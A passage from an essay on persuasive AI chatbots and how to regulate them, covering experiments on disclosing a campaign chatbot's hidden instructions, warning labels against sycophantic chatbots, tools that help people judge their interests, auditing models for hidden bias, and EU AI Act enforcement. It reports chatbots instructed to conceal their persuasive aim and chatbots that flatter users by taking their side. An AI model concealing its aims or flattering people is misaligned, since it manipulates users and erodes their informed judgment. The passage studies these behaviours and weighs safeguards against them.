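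This is the most promising result for any kind of label, but it may overstate what disclosure would do. People learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim all at once. Learning about the concealment might account for much of the effect, and an honest campaign would have no concealment to reveal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people could get used to such notices and that campaigns could describe their instructions falsely, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Weak enforcement would reward cheating because, by these figures, a campaign that hid its instructions would move people about twice as far as a rival that published them.

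Warnings also seem to work less well against flattery than against argument. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. One possible reason is that they still felt just as understood. They may also have assumed that flattery only works on other people.

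### Helping people see where their interests lie

Some people who worry about concentrated power favour "epistemic interventions", meaning tools and institutions that help people judge what is true and what is good for them. These might include software that traces who is behind a message, or an assistant that works out how a proposed law would affect its user.

One argument for them is that control of information has often mattered when leaders dismantled democracies or staged coups. Boese and colleagues find that freedom of expression and the freedom of civil society usually decline first, though other scholars find a different order. Another argument is that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader who wanted to remove the limits on her power would struggle to win a referendum or a vote in parliament, unless most people really would gain from it. She could still become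 strong enough to act without their consent, or make a deal with powerful companies at the public's expense. But people who understood their interests should have foreseen this and organised against it.

Sceptics can reply that people who understand their interests may still not act, like the ten thousand members who all want to leave but each expect the others to stay. People may also have little to withhold once machines do most of the work. And cause and effect might be reversed in the historical pattern, since a ruler may silence newspapers because she is already strong enough to do so.

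The supposition that everyone understands their interests also goes far beyond what any tool could achieve. The people who least need a fact-checking assistant may be the most eager to use one. An assistant that told people what their real interests were would itself be a powerful persuader, and Berlin's warning about those who claim to know others' real interests would apply to its supplier. A tool that only shows who paid for a message is safer in this respect, and the experiment with disclosed instructions suggests that this kind of information can help.

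The argument therefore seems strongest for the early stages of a power grab, when votes and court rulings still count. Even then, giving the tools to judges and journalists, whom Hadshar considers important checks on power, may be more useful than trying to enlighten everybody.

### Rival suppliers and hidden bias

Competition among suppliers protects a cause better when they decide independently whether to argue for it. Suppose each of five suppliers has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if they decide independently, but it could be close to 20% if they all follow the same law.

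Open access lets anyone download a model and run it, so the supplier can no longer refuse access or stop a fraud or an influence operation. The AI Act exempts some open-source systems from its rules, but not from the ban on manipulation or the duty to tell people they are talking with AI. To enforce either, an authority would still have to find whoever was running the system.

Competition does less to limit bias that users can't see. A supplier could publish the instructions it gives its assistant, including any cause or product it tells the assistant to promote. The EU already requires something similar for political advertisements, which must name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain how. That regulation does not cover chatbots. Published instructions would also leave out any preference a model acquired in training.

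Outsiders could look for such a preference by having the model argue both sides of an issue with randomly chosen people. One side may have better arguments, so they would need to compare models from several suppliers. If only one model did unusually badly when arguing one side, that would be a reason to investigate.

Small biases would be expensive to find. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the effect of disclosing instructions to within about 2.4 points. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so measuring a difference to within half a point would take (2.4 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 23 times as many, or about 11,500 per group. Paying the 23,000 people in two groups £12 an hour for a 20-minute test would cost £92,000. A regulator could afford several such tests a year, but most charities and newspapers could not.

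### Free speech and who would enforce the rules

A rule that weakens a manipulative campaign can weaken an honest one too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments may want to use chatbots to inform people and build support in a crisis, and that they could lose influence and goodwill through disclosure. A health department might then persuade fewer people to get a vaccine.

Bans on manipulation carry a greater risk, because a government could call its opponents' most effective arguments manipulative. Narrow definitions and a requirement to prove serious harm make this harder, but they also leave much political persuasion outside the European ban. It is difficult to see how a legislature could close that gap without also threatening ordinary campaigning. Disclosure rules are less dangerous because an official only has to check whether a campaign has described its chatbot truthfully,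 not judge the chatbot's arguments. The law of undue influence is safer still for speech, since no official approves anything in advance and a judge hears both sides, but it helps only people who go to court, and only after they have made the gift.

The European authorities have a lot to watch. According to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the AI Office handles systems from companies that also built the underlying model, as well as systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. A panel of 60 outside experts supports the work, and the Commission has set up channels for the public and whistleblowers to report violations.

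Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

A government can also be the persuader. The AI Act's ban covers public authorities, but each member state decides whether and to what extent its own authorities can be fined for breaking it. A government that used manipulative AI on its citizens might therefore face no fine, under rules its own parliament had written.
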